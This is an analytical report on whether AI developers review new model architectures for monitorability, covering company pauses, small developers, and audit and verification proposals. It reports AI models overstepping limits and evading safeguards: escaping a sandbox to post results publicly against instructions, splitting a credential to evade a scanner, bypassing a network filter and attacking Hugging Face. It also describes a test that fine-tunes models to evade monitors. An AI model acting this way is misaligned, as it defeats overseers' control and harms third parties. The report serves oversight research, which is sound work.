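OpenAI's staff have spoken against going much further. Korbak wrote that the day a frontier developer trains a frontier-scale recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model would be among the darkest of the current AI era. He said this had not happened, and that he would love developers to commit jointly to never doing it. If Astra is looped, he must be using "recurrent" for something more extreme. A joint commitment would need to define "recurrent", probably with a limit on depth; otherwise each company could decide that its own loops didn't count. According to Axios, Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been talking to outside organisations about possible concrete standards.

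Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have called for developers to preserve transparent architectures, through voluntary commitments or possibly regulation. They want any developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that its model is no harder to monitor. Google has not committed to their proposal, and DiffusionGemma suggests that it would rather test such designs than rule them out.

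Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether it would use opaque recurrence. The Turkish news site Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a TechCrunch account of The Information's report that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique. This account is third-hand, and any serious developer would discuss a technique it thought a rival was using.

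### Pauses, a shelved release and a dropped pledge

The companies have rarely reviewed an architecture, so their behaviour after other bad news is the best guide to what they would do if a review found problems. OpenAI has stopped work several times in 2026.

The first of these pauses involved a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when staff began using it. For one task, they told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for a submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its work publicly. In another task, a scanner blocked the model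 from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them later.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. The company withdrew the model from internal use, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

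These safeguards did not cover everything OpenAI was running. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face. *Transparency Disclosures* recounts that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been switched on. In a public exchange, Korbak explained that the company had mistakenly considered its sandboxes good enough to stop models doing harm during evaluations. By then OpenAI had watched one model get out of a sandbox in about an hour, but it had applied that lesson to one model's internal use and not to its evaluations.

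The larger pauses came after that attack. In August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release of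 GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic has also stopped work after incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured security evaluations. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

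But earlier in the year, Anthropic had weakened its formal commitment to pausing. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the same day internal use of Mythos Preview began.

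One argument for the change is that a company that pauses while close rivals continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. Another is that withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it. But a pledge to pause would be most useful in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to cut a review short. Developers could drop any similar pledge to review new architectures in the same way.

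Anthropic paused in August, when the stricter pledge was no longer in force, which shows that a company can hold back without having promised to. Its written policy is therefore an imperfect guide to its conduct, because it may do more or less than the policy requires.

### Whether restraint came before harm

Most of these pauses came after something went wrong. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model after it escaped its sandbox, and suspended training in August after the attack on Hugging Face. The September pause and Anthropic's pause also followed incidents.

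Two decisions were more preventive. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview before the public had access to it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, after planning a release date. Shelving it is the strongest evidence that OpenAI will give up something valuable after a bad result, although the company was already under heavy pressure over earlier incidents.

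OpenAI argues that some of this learning has to happen in limited, monitored use, because no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. Its experience with its long-running model partly supports this argument. The harm was small and OpenAI ended up with better tests, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a trial.

None of the known pauses followed a change in architecture or a drop in monitorability. Astra, which had the one clearly bad monitorability result, was still released. This is roughly what one would expect if companies respond mainly to harm they bear themselves. A developer whose agents break into another company faces investigators and reporters within weeks, but nothing visible happens when its model becomes harder to monitor, and the eventual harm may fall on someone else.

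Astra attracted criticism, and *Transparency Disclosures* concludes from the release that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Pachocki has since promised that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed". The pauses later that month suggest he meant it, but he did not say what level of monitorability would make this necessary.

Stopping after incidents also depends on noticing them. OpenAI could tell that its long-running model was evading a scanner partly because the evasion was described in the model's written reasoning. If such plans appeared only in a model's internal states, the company would find fewer incidents and so pause less often, even if the model misbehaved just as much.

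## How newer and smaller developers differ

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the resources to review a new architecture thoroughly. Many unusual designs come from developers that don't, or that have little reason to do such a review. People call these developers "smaller", which can mean fewer staff, less capable models or less to lose. Each of these affects self-review differently, and a company can be small in one respect and large in another.

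### Staff, capability and stakes

A developer with few staff will review slowly. Anthropic's team ran about a dozen assessments of Claude Mythos Preview in parallel, but a developer with two or three researchers would have to run them one after another and stop other work while they did. The reviewers would also be the people who built the model. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) presents a family of looped models called Loopie. According to the paper's statement of contributions, one researcher did the training, the experimental implementation and the writing, and two of the seven authors worked on it as interns. On a team like that, an independent reviewer would almost have to come from outside.

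A developer with weak models can reasonably review less. For a model that can do little harm, the best choice may be a review of a few hours or no review at all, so a missing review doesn't always mean the developer was careless.

The more worrying difference is that small developers have less to lose. In the earlier illustration, a defect had a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in harm. A start-up worth $100 million can't lose more than its whole value, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million. If the search for defects takes about 20 days, the first day of review is worth only $50,000 to the start-up. If it spends $20 million a year and each day of review delays its income by a day, that day costs it about $55,000, so it would release the model at once. Its founders might still be careful because an accident could end the company, but they would have no more reason to avoid a $20 billion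 accident than a $100 million one.

### What came with three looped models

Nanbeige4.2-3B, the small model that runs 22 layers twice, comes from a laboratory at Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company. The main text of its technical report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), mentions safety only as one of several qualities that the laboratory rewarded in training. In the model card, the laboratory says it placed "great emphasis on model safety", warns that the model may still produce harmful content, and disclaims responsibility for the consequences of spreading that content. The card lists three benchmarks under "Alignment", but they test how well the model handles long documents, follows instructions and does recruitment tasks. Neither document reports how the model responds to dangerous requests or whether a monitor can follow its reasoning.

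A reviewer would have had good grounds to check the model's written reasoning, because the laboratory trained the model to write less of it. One stage of training, meant mainly to reduce repetition and malformed answers, cut average output on a set of coding problems from about 25,900 tokens to 15,200, while accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. A later stage penalised long answers, most heavily on problems the model could already solve reliably. This is good engineering, but shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor, and looping could add to the effect.

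The laboratory also tried letting both passes share one key-value cache. This halved the cache's size, but in some designs sharing a cache removes the limit on hidden computation. The laboratory rejected the idea because the model performed worse, and gives no sign that it considered monitorability.

Loopie's paper has no section on safety. Gao and colleagues explain that limited computing power kept the later stages of training mainly to mathematics and code, and that they did not explore alignment with people's conversational preferences in depth. When *Loop the Loopies!*, in the newsletter ArXivIQ (2026), covered the paper on 23 July, the links to the weights and code did not yet work. Such an interval would be a convenient time for outsiders to examine a design, if the developer were willing to wait.

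Ouro's developers did more testing. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), they gave their models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had another AI model score each response for harmfulness. They repeated the test with one to eight loops, though they had trained the models with only four. More loops made the models safer, even beyond four. With four loops, the versions trained for reasoning gave harmful responses 0.9% and 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% for an ordinary model of similar size. They also measured how often the model's answers to 1,000 pairs of questions agreed from one loop to the next.

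A model whose users can change the number of loops should be tested at several loop counts. But a model could refuse every harmful request and still be hard to monitor. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) notes that the safety results for looped models concern the final output, and its authors know of no test of whether safe behaviour survives a disturbance to the model's internal state.

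Basic facts in a model card can be wrong. Raschka found that the card for one looped model, apparently Ouro, lists 24 layers, while the released configuration has 48. An examiner who relied on the card would have underestimated the model's depth by about half.

| Model | Developer | Layer passes per token | Test of harmful responses | Test of monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | Boss Zhipin | 44 | None reported | None reported |
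| Loopie (20 billion parameters) | IQuest Research | 54 | None reported | None reported |
| Ouro | ByteDance | 192 | Yes, with 1 to 8 loops | None reported |

Only one of the three releases, ByteDance's, came with a test of harmful responses, and none came with a test of whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies. Three releases are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what one would expect if safety testing depends on having staff to do it.

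The omissions are less alarming for Nanbeige and Loopie than they may look, because neither design seems to leave much more room for hidden reasoning than an ordinary model does. Loopie runs its 27 layers twice, making 54 layer passes, against 48 in the ordinary model its developers compared it with. Nanbeige makes only 44. A sensible depth threshold might not require a review of either.

The habit matters more than these two models because their developers plan to keep changing the design. Nanbeige is already training a successor that loops only some of its layers, and it also plans to release larger models.

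### Why newcomers choose unusual designs

A developer short of computing power has a strong reason to experiment. Gao and colleagues report that Loopie substantially outperformed an ordinary model that took about the same time to train. Loopie did roughly 42% more arithmetic in its layers but stored fewer of them, and the memory this saved let each chip process twice as many examples at once. These are the developers' own tests, on models much smaller than the leading ones. If the result holds at larger scale, looping saves training time as well as memory, and a newcomer that can't outspend OpenAI would give up an advantage by avoiding it.

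Some start-ups have built their whole business on an unusual architecture. Inception Labs sells text diffusion models, which it promotes for their speed, and Liquid AI builds models that replace much of a transformer's attention with other operations. A start-up with only one design would find it much harder than an established developer to conclude that its architecture can't be monitored, because it has no previous design to sell instead.

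### How outside experts rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine leading companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

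| Company | Score | Published a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No |

The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023. But age and size don't explain the rest of the ranking, and a company's priorities seem to matter at least as much as its resources. Anthropic scored highest, though it is much younger than Google DeepMind or Meta. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai scored almost the same, though Alibaba Cloud belongs to a far larger company. xAI isn't short of money, but the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team or any procedure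 connecting a breached risk threshold to deployment decisions.

The index probably favours companies that publish more. Most of the evidence is public, information sharing accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, and answering the survey is an indicator. The five companies that answered it are also the top five. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a careful company that published little would score badly. The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, which means a company that exaggerated its precautions might score well.

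Averaging the other five grades, without information sharing, changes the order only by moving Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai. This is a partial check, because what a company publishes affects its other grades too. The grades for current harms depend less on disclosure, since outsiders can run many of the benchmarks themselves. In that area, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C-, Meta and DeepSeek each got a D-, and xAI and Mistral failed. Publication may therefore explain some of the American leaders' advantage over the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, but it is unlikely to explain all the failing grades.

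The established companies also scored poorly. None got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced systems. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only "after some period of broad internal use", so the company could not have used their complete results to decide whether staff should have it. The evidence stops at 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

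The index has no indicator for how well a company would review a new architecture, and one reviewer dismissed chain-of-thought monitoring altogether as untrustworthy. The index also leaves out the developers of Nanbeige and Loopie, because it covers only companies that build frontier models or have recently done so.

### How long a model stays too weak to matter

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If OpenAI or Anthropic restricts a model because of what it can do, someone else may publish the weights of a comparable model a few months later. The best argument for leaving small developers alone, that their models can't do much harm, therefore soon stops applying to those who make the leading open-weight models. Epoch's estimate concerns general ability, so the lag in a particular skill such as hacking could be longer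 or shorter.

At a four-month lag, the leading open-weight models would fall within Redwood Research's proposed six-month cut-off for architecture reviews, regardless of developer size. The cut-off would exclude Nanbeige4.2-3B by a wide margin.

Small models are also improving quickly. On a benchmark of real software faults, Nanbeige's model solved 63.6%, while a model from Alibaba's Qwen family with more than twice as many parameters solved 53.1%. Nanbeige ran these tests itself, and developers can tune small models to do well on benchmark tasks. Still, a fixed size limit would identify harmless models less reliably each year.

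Nanbeige also intends its model to work as a personal assistant on the user's own computer. A mistake there would usually harm only one person, but the developer has no way to watch for it. Only the user can read the model's reasoning, and few users will. This is a reason to tell users how much of the reasoning they can expect to see, but it doesn't justify a month's delay.

Publishing the weights lets outsiders find faults that a small team missed. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes problems that made the model unusable as an agent on Apple computers, which its authors fixed. But anyone who ran the model this way would have noticed that something was wrong. A model that has become harder to monitor may still work perfectly, so users are much less likely to discover the change by accident.

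If a newcomer released a powerful model without reviewing its architecture, OpenAI or Google could also cite that release as a reason to shorten their own reviews. The index's reviewers complained that leading developers' safety frameworks let the companies relax their precautions when competitors don't take similar ones.

### Who falls outside the state laws

California's SB 53 separates developers by training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, and must report serious safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework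 and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

New York's amended RAISE Act reserves its main duties for developers above the same revenue figure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the New York law and Illinois's SB 315 as similar frameworks inspired by California's law. Their shared idea is to trust companies to design their own precautions while giving government a way to check their claims.

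Training Nanbeige4.2-3B took an estimated 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth of California's threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. With 3 billion parameters and 28 trillion tokens, that comes to about 5 × 10²³ operations, and the second pass doubles it. Leaving out a model like this is reasonable.

A much more capable newcomer could also avoid most of the duties. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but few customers could train a model above the computing threshold without counting as a large developer. It would have to publish basic information about the model, but no assessment of catastrophic risk. And because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company could pass $500 million in February and stay exempt until the following January. Open-weight models may catch up with the frontier in less than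 half that time.

A developer that found a more efficient way to train could stay below 10²⁶ operations and so not be covered by the law. This is a problem for architecture reviews, because efficiency is one of the main reasons to adopt a new architecture. However, California's threshold includes the original training run as well as later modifications, so a start-up that turned someone else's very large open-weight model into a looped one would also have to count the original model's training.

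Revenue indicates fairly well how much paperwork a company can afford, but it is a poor measure of what the company's model can do. *Trust but Verify* lists the question of which companies to cover among the design choices California faces as it implements SB 53.

### What would help small developers review

Free measuring tools, such as Google DeepMind's depth calculator and the public part of OpenAI's monitorability tests, would partly make up for small developers' shortage of staff. These developers may also already have some of the data they need. In reply to a user's question, Nanbeige said that it monitors training signals after the first of its model's two passes, and that this pass seems to form high-level representations rather than do coarse reasoning. A laboratory that already monitors such signals for engineering reasons could publish a short analysis with little extra work.

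The websites that host open-weight models could encourage this by adding a few fields to the standard model card: the number of loops, the greatest depth at which the model works well, whether loops share a cache, and the result of any monitorability test. A developer could fill in most of them in an afternoon. It could leave them blank, but users would see that it had not answered.

Monitorability tests take more skill, which a shared testing service could provide. Its staff would see many unusual designs each year, while a start-up might see only its own. A start-up's architecture may be its most valuable asset, so the service would have to keep designs secret, and competitors should not run it. Funding the service is harder. The index's reviewers thought that fees from developers limited the independence of some existing outside testers, and a small developer might not be able to pay them.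 Public money or a levy on the largest developers would avoid both problems. The service would also need enough staff to keep queues short, since start-ups are less able to survive a delay of several months.

Duties that grow with capability would keep the burden on developers of weak models low. Any developer releasing a looped or latent-reasoning model could be required to publish the model's depth, which takes almost no effort. A developer whose model came within about six months of the frontier would also have to test its monitorability and wait for the results. If it planned to publish the weights, it would have to finish the tests first. Who pays for the tests could still depend on revenue. Scaling duties with capability would also weaken the objection that mandatory reviews protect incumbents, because a start-up would face the expensive duties only once its model could compete with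 theirs.

Developers would have to estimate a model's capability before training it and book the testing early, and some would try to stay just below the limit. Tools and subsidised testing would help developers that want to review their models but lack the means, but would have much less effect on a company that has little to lose and would rather not know what a review would find.

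## Outside checks on a developer's own review

A developer that would rather not know what a review would find may still hold one if outsiders can tell whether it did. Outsiders can check a company's work in several ways that don't give a government the power to refuse a release. The value of these checks depends on who the checkers are, what the company lets them see, who pays them, and what happens when they find a problem.

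### Verifying depth without seeing the design

In September 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Redwood Research published the proposal that comes closest to an outside architecture review. Redwood asks companies to report their models' opaque serial depth and let outsiders verify the figures. It also asks them to share their evidence on monitorability and publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning.

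The depth reports would cover general-purpose models near the frontier, including research prototypes that never leave the company. Ideally, each report would give the depth of the deepest model in more than trivial use and of the models that staff use most. A company that reported only on its most-used models could hide one extreme system, while a report on only the deepest model might describe a system that hardly anyone uses.

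An evaluator could verify these figures without seeing the architecture. The company would publish how it calculates them and apply the same method to an open-weight model, so that anyone could repeat the calculation for that model. If the method gave 20,000 steps for the open model and 30,000 for the secret one, the company would report that its model has 1.5 times the open model's depth. The evaluator would then interview employees who know the secret design and ask, for instance, whether the calculation leaves out any loops or shared caches. Any employee who knew the figure was wrong could tell the evaluator through a whistleblowing process.

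To report a deliberately false figure, a company would need everyone who knew better to stay quiet, which is hard to arrange in a large engineering team. Honest mistakes are harder to catch. If the employees who did the calculation had overlooked a shared cache, they would repeat the wrong figure believing it was right. The company might also choose which employees the evaluator met. An evaluator could reduce both problems by bringing Google DeepMind's depth program and watching the company run it on the company's own computers, so that only the final number was shared outside. Someone would still have to confirm that the code belonged to the model in use. Redwood Research also suggests testing what the model can do without written reasoning. This would provide a second check, since a surprisingly high score would be a good reason to ask again about depth.

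### Testing the company's evidence

Under the second part of the proposal, outside experts would see a company's unredacted monitorability results. They would run their own experiments, judge whether the company had described its results accurately, and publish their findings without revealing trade secrets. Redwood Research suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new design sharply increases depth.

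One suggested experiment gives a model an ordinary software task and a harmful side task to complete without its monitor noticing. Examiners first tell the model not to get caught, then improve the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Some fine-tuning is necessary because a model that was deliberately underperforming would otherwise make the monitor look more effective than it is.

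Examiners could also study misbehaviour from real use and look for the largest steps of reasoning that the model never wrote down. In a more expensive test, researchers would build models with known faults and ask auditors to diagnose them, partly by reading the models' reasoning. A good diagnosis would cover what the model does wrong, what it is trying to achieve, what triggers the fault and which part of training caused it. If auditors could do this with a company's old architecture but not with its new one, they would have found a loss that might not show up in a simple detection rate.

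In the policy, the company would explain which designs it considers risky, what evidence would convince it that such a design was still monitorable, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. This would be a change, because in the reviews described earlier, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never named in advance a result that would make them stop. The company could still relax its policy later, but it would have to do so publicly. Redwood Research also wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff goes into such designs, which could warn outsiders well before a finished model appeared.

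The proposal is limited to disclosure. It sets no waiting period and gives the experts no power to delay a model, so a bad finding would lead to a critical public report and perhaps nothing else. It also leaves open who would pay the experts. Six months is a long gap between reviews. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra eight weeks apart, so both models could have come out between two reviews. The extra review after a sharp rise in depth would fill that gap, but Redwood Research mentions it only as a possibility. A company that adopted the proposal should make that review compulsory and finish it before its staff start using the model for ordinary work.

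### What the leading companies leave out

Outsiders can learn something from what companies already publish. In July 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers give qualified outsiders access to the chain of thought and report four indicators. The November update adds a fifth indicator, which combines that access with details of the architecture.

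The original four concern the written reasoning and the monitor that reads it. For naturalness, an AI grader calibrated against human ratings scores the text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Faithfulness needs several tests, such as checking whether the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer, and whether disrupting or rewording the reasoning hurts the result. If rewording hurts, the exact words may have carried hidden information. Detection is measured by the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor. Uplift is how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions.

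Outsiders can't repeat any of these tests without the raw reasoning, so access to it comes first. Architecture details matter because a model can keep writing a chain of thought after it has stopped depending on it. They are also among the hardest things to get. *Transparency Disclosures* scored 21 possible disclosures on five criteria, with a maximum total of 25. Access to raw reasoning scored 22. Architecture details scored 17, with only 2 out of 5 for how realistic it is to expect developers to agree. One researcher assigned the scores and another reviewed them, so they are a rough guide.

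Ordinary outsiders cannot get some of the most useful information. Training pressure on a model's written reasoning received the highest score for informativeness, because it is the best-documented cause of reasoning that hides a model's intentions. But it received the lowest possible score for outside verification, and the researchers left it out of their indicators. Outsiders would probably have missed Anthropic's accidental pressure on its models' reasoning if the company had not reported it.

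In the comparison of the three leading developers, disclosures were complete only for uplift. None of the three reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but does not systematically include it in its safety reports. All three companies publish evidence on whether the reasoning is legible, but they define and measure legibility differently. They have no standard benchmark for detection, so nobody can use the published figures to rank their monitors. A partial mark typically meant that a company had covered only one subject or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or given summaries instead of raw data.

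*Transparency Disclosures* concludes that reporting all the indicators is feasible because at least one company has already reported each one. That is too generous, since for four of the five indicators no company has made more than a partial disclosure. The audit also gives a single mark for access and architecture together. This matters for an architecture review, because a company that let evaluators read its models' reasoning but told them nothing about the design could get the same partial mark as one that explained the design but didn't let them read the reasoning.

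Publishing a bad result can bring public pressure on a developer. After OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability, Senator Chris Van Hollen publicly pressed Sam Altman about the company's claims for the model, but OpenAI had already released it. Disclosing results every quarter or with each new model, as the researchers suggest, would give critics more information but no more time before a release.

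### Norms that nobody enforces

The Frontier Model Forum published recommendations in January 2026, months before the argument over Astra. It asks developers to create and publish monitorability tests, to avoid training the chain of thought to look nice, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, and to use monitorability scores when making decisions about algorithms, data and designs.

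The norms on training and architecture both apply only "all else equal", and the forum says other considerations may override several of its recommendations. A developer could therefore adopt a looped design because it saves memory and still claim to have followed the norm. Nobody checks whether developers comply, and the forum names no penalty for those that don't. The norms are still useful as a public statement that the industry considers harm to monitoring a serious drawback of latent reasoning.

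The forum chose not to recommend publishing internal chains of thought. Developers who knew that the public would read the text might train their models to clean it up, which would make it less informative. This is a good argument against full publication, but a much weaker one against giving a few evaluators confidential access. Evaluators have no reason to be embarrassed by ugly reasoning and would want to know if a company had cleaned it up.

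### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works within a developer while remaining independent of it. The evaluator could follow a new design from its first prototype, question the engineers and read the model's raw reasoning. With access to training records, they could also check for pressure on the chain of thought, which is hard to verify from outside. *Transparency Disclosures* recommends that embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation repeat its audit with this deeper access.

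Companies have already given outside evaluators similar access for short periods. In a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, participating developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. But access is still voluntary and developers can limit it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both kept control over what they share.

Embedded evaluators' independence would depend largely on their contract. If the developer pays their salaries, their position is uncomfortably close to that of the Boeing employees who approved designs on behalf of the aviation regulator. The contract should let evaluators publish disagreements without the company's permission and require the company to explain publicly if it ends the arrangement early. Without such terms, an evaluator who found a serious problem could do little except report it to people at the company who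 already knew about it.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The agreement creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

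Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company promised to set up an in-house team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to check the safety of its models. By the same day, the companies must announce how they will put internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by then to review compliance.

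Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the minimum standards the auditor should apply. An auditor who starts early could help improve the controls, but could also end up advising on the standards and then judging whether the company has met them. The board meeting is the only reported milestone that provides for anyone to consider whether a company has complied, and it is worded more weakly than the others.

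None of these milestones mentions architecture or monitorability. One of the planned controls is meant to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company that relies on a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour should have to show its auditor that the monitor still works, and this requirement could bring architecture review into the accord.

Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the same statement, says the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. This could give the forum's norms the auditor they have lacked, but the companies would be writing the standards, choosing the auditor and paying for the audit.

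Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, have signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with the governments of Canada, France and four other countries. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta have not signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. For Mistral, which has not published a safety framework, even limited outside testing could be a significant step.

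### Verification in California and New York

California is trying to make outside checks more independent. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed both and, in a September executive order, told state agencies to implement them quickly.

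On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that go further. According to Random Lengths News, a Californian newspaper whose account closely follows the governor's case, the state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. California could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The state would need new legal powers for at least some of these proposals.

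Testing during training would suit an architecture review well, because a company can still abandon a design then without losing most of its investment. A shutdown power would help less, since a fall in monitorability is rarely an emergency. The baseline standards would be a better place for a minimum level of monitorability. Without that minimum, a verification organisation might confirm that a company had complied with its own procedures but never check whether anyone could still follow the model's reasoning. The newspaper doesn't report who would pay the verifiers.

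New York Governor Kathy Hochul has launched a publicly backed testing centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will be able to use Empire AI, a $500 million computing partnership between the state and private institutions. The scientists don't depend on fees from developers, and the centre will give its evidence to public officials.

Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, but the Act won't give the centre access to unreleased models. The centre couldn't verify Astra's depth, and it would struggle to measure what Astra can do without written reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't offer that mode to the public.

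The centre could do far more with open-weight models. Anyone can calculate the depth of a model like Ouro, change its number of loops and test whether a monitor can follow it. The developers of Ouro, Nanbeige and Loopie reported no such tests, so a public laboratory with plenty of computing power could run them. It would have to wait until the weights were public, unless a developer sent them early.

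| Arrangement | Who checks | What they can see | Who pays | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's proposal | Outside experts | Full test results, and depth verified through interviews | Not specified | A public report |
| Frontier Model Forum's norms | Nobody | What companies publish | Nobody | No set response |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent staff inside the company | Whatever the company agrees to | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
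| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Unclear | The company | A board committee may consider it |
| California's laws and recommendations | Independent verifiers and registered auditors | Models from training onwards, if the state adopts the proposals | Unclear | Shutdown in an emergency, if the state adopts the proposals |
| New York's centre | University scientists | Public models and disclosures | Mainly public money | Evidence for officials |

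### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor hired by a company can lose the contract by being too strict. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article about a "giant loophole" in the White House accord, Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance.

California's registry could keep out auditors with obvious conflicts of interest, but a company that could pick anyone on the list could still look for the most lenient auditor. The state could assign auditors instead, or developers could pay into a common fund whose managers chose them. Publishing each auditor's findings across several companies would also help, because outsiders could see whether an auditor never found anything wrong.

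Evaluators who don't depend on a single client can still have conflicts of interest, because people move between companies, governments and advisory organisations. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, names eighteen writers and advisers. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves aren't improper, and experience inside a developer makes someone a better evaluator. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to review it leniently.

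Even a fully independent auditor has to measure something that matters. An AI auditor who confirmed only that a developer had spent 30 days on a review would repeat the mistake of Responsible Care's certifiers, who checked companies' management systems but not their emissions.

### Trade secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict outside evaluators' access. A rival could train its own models on raw chains of thought, and these sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Architectural details could also leak, especially if one evaluator works with several competitors.

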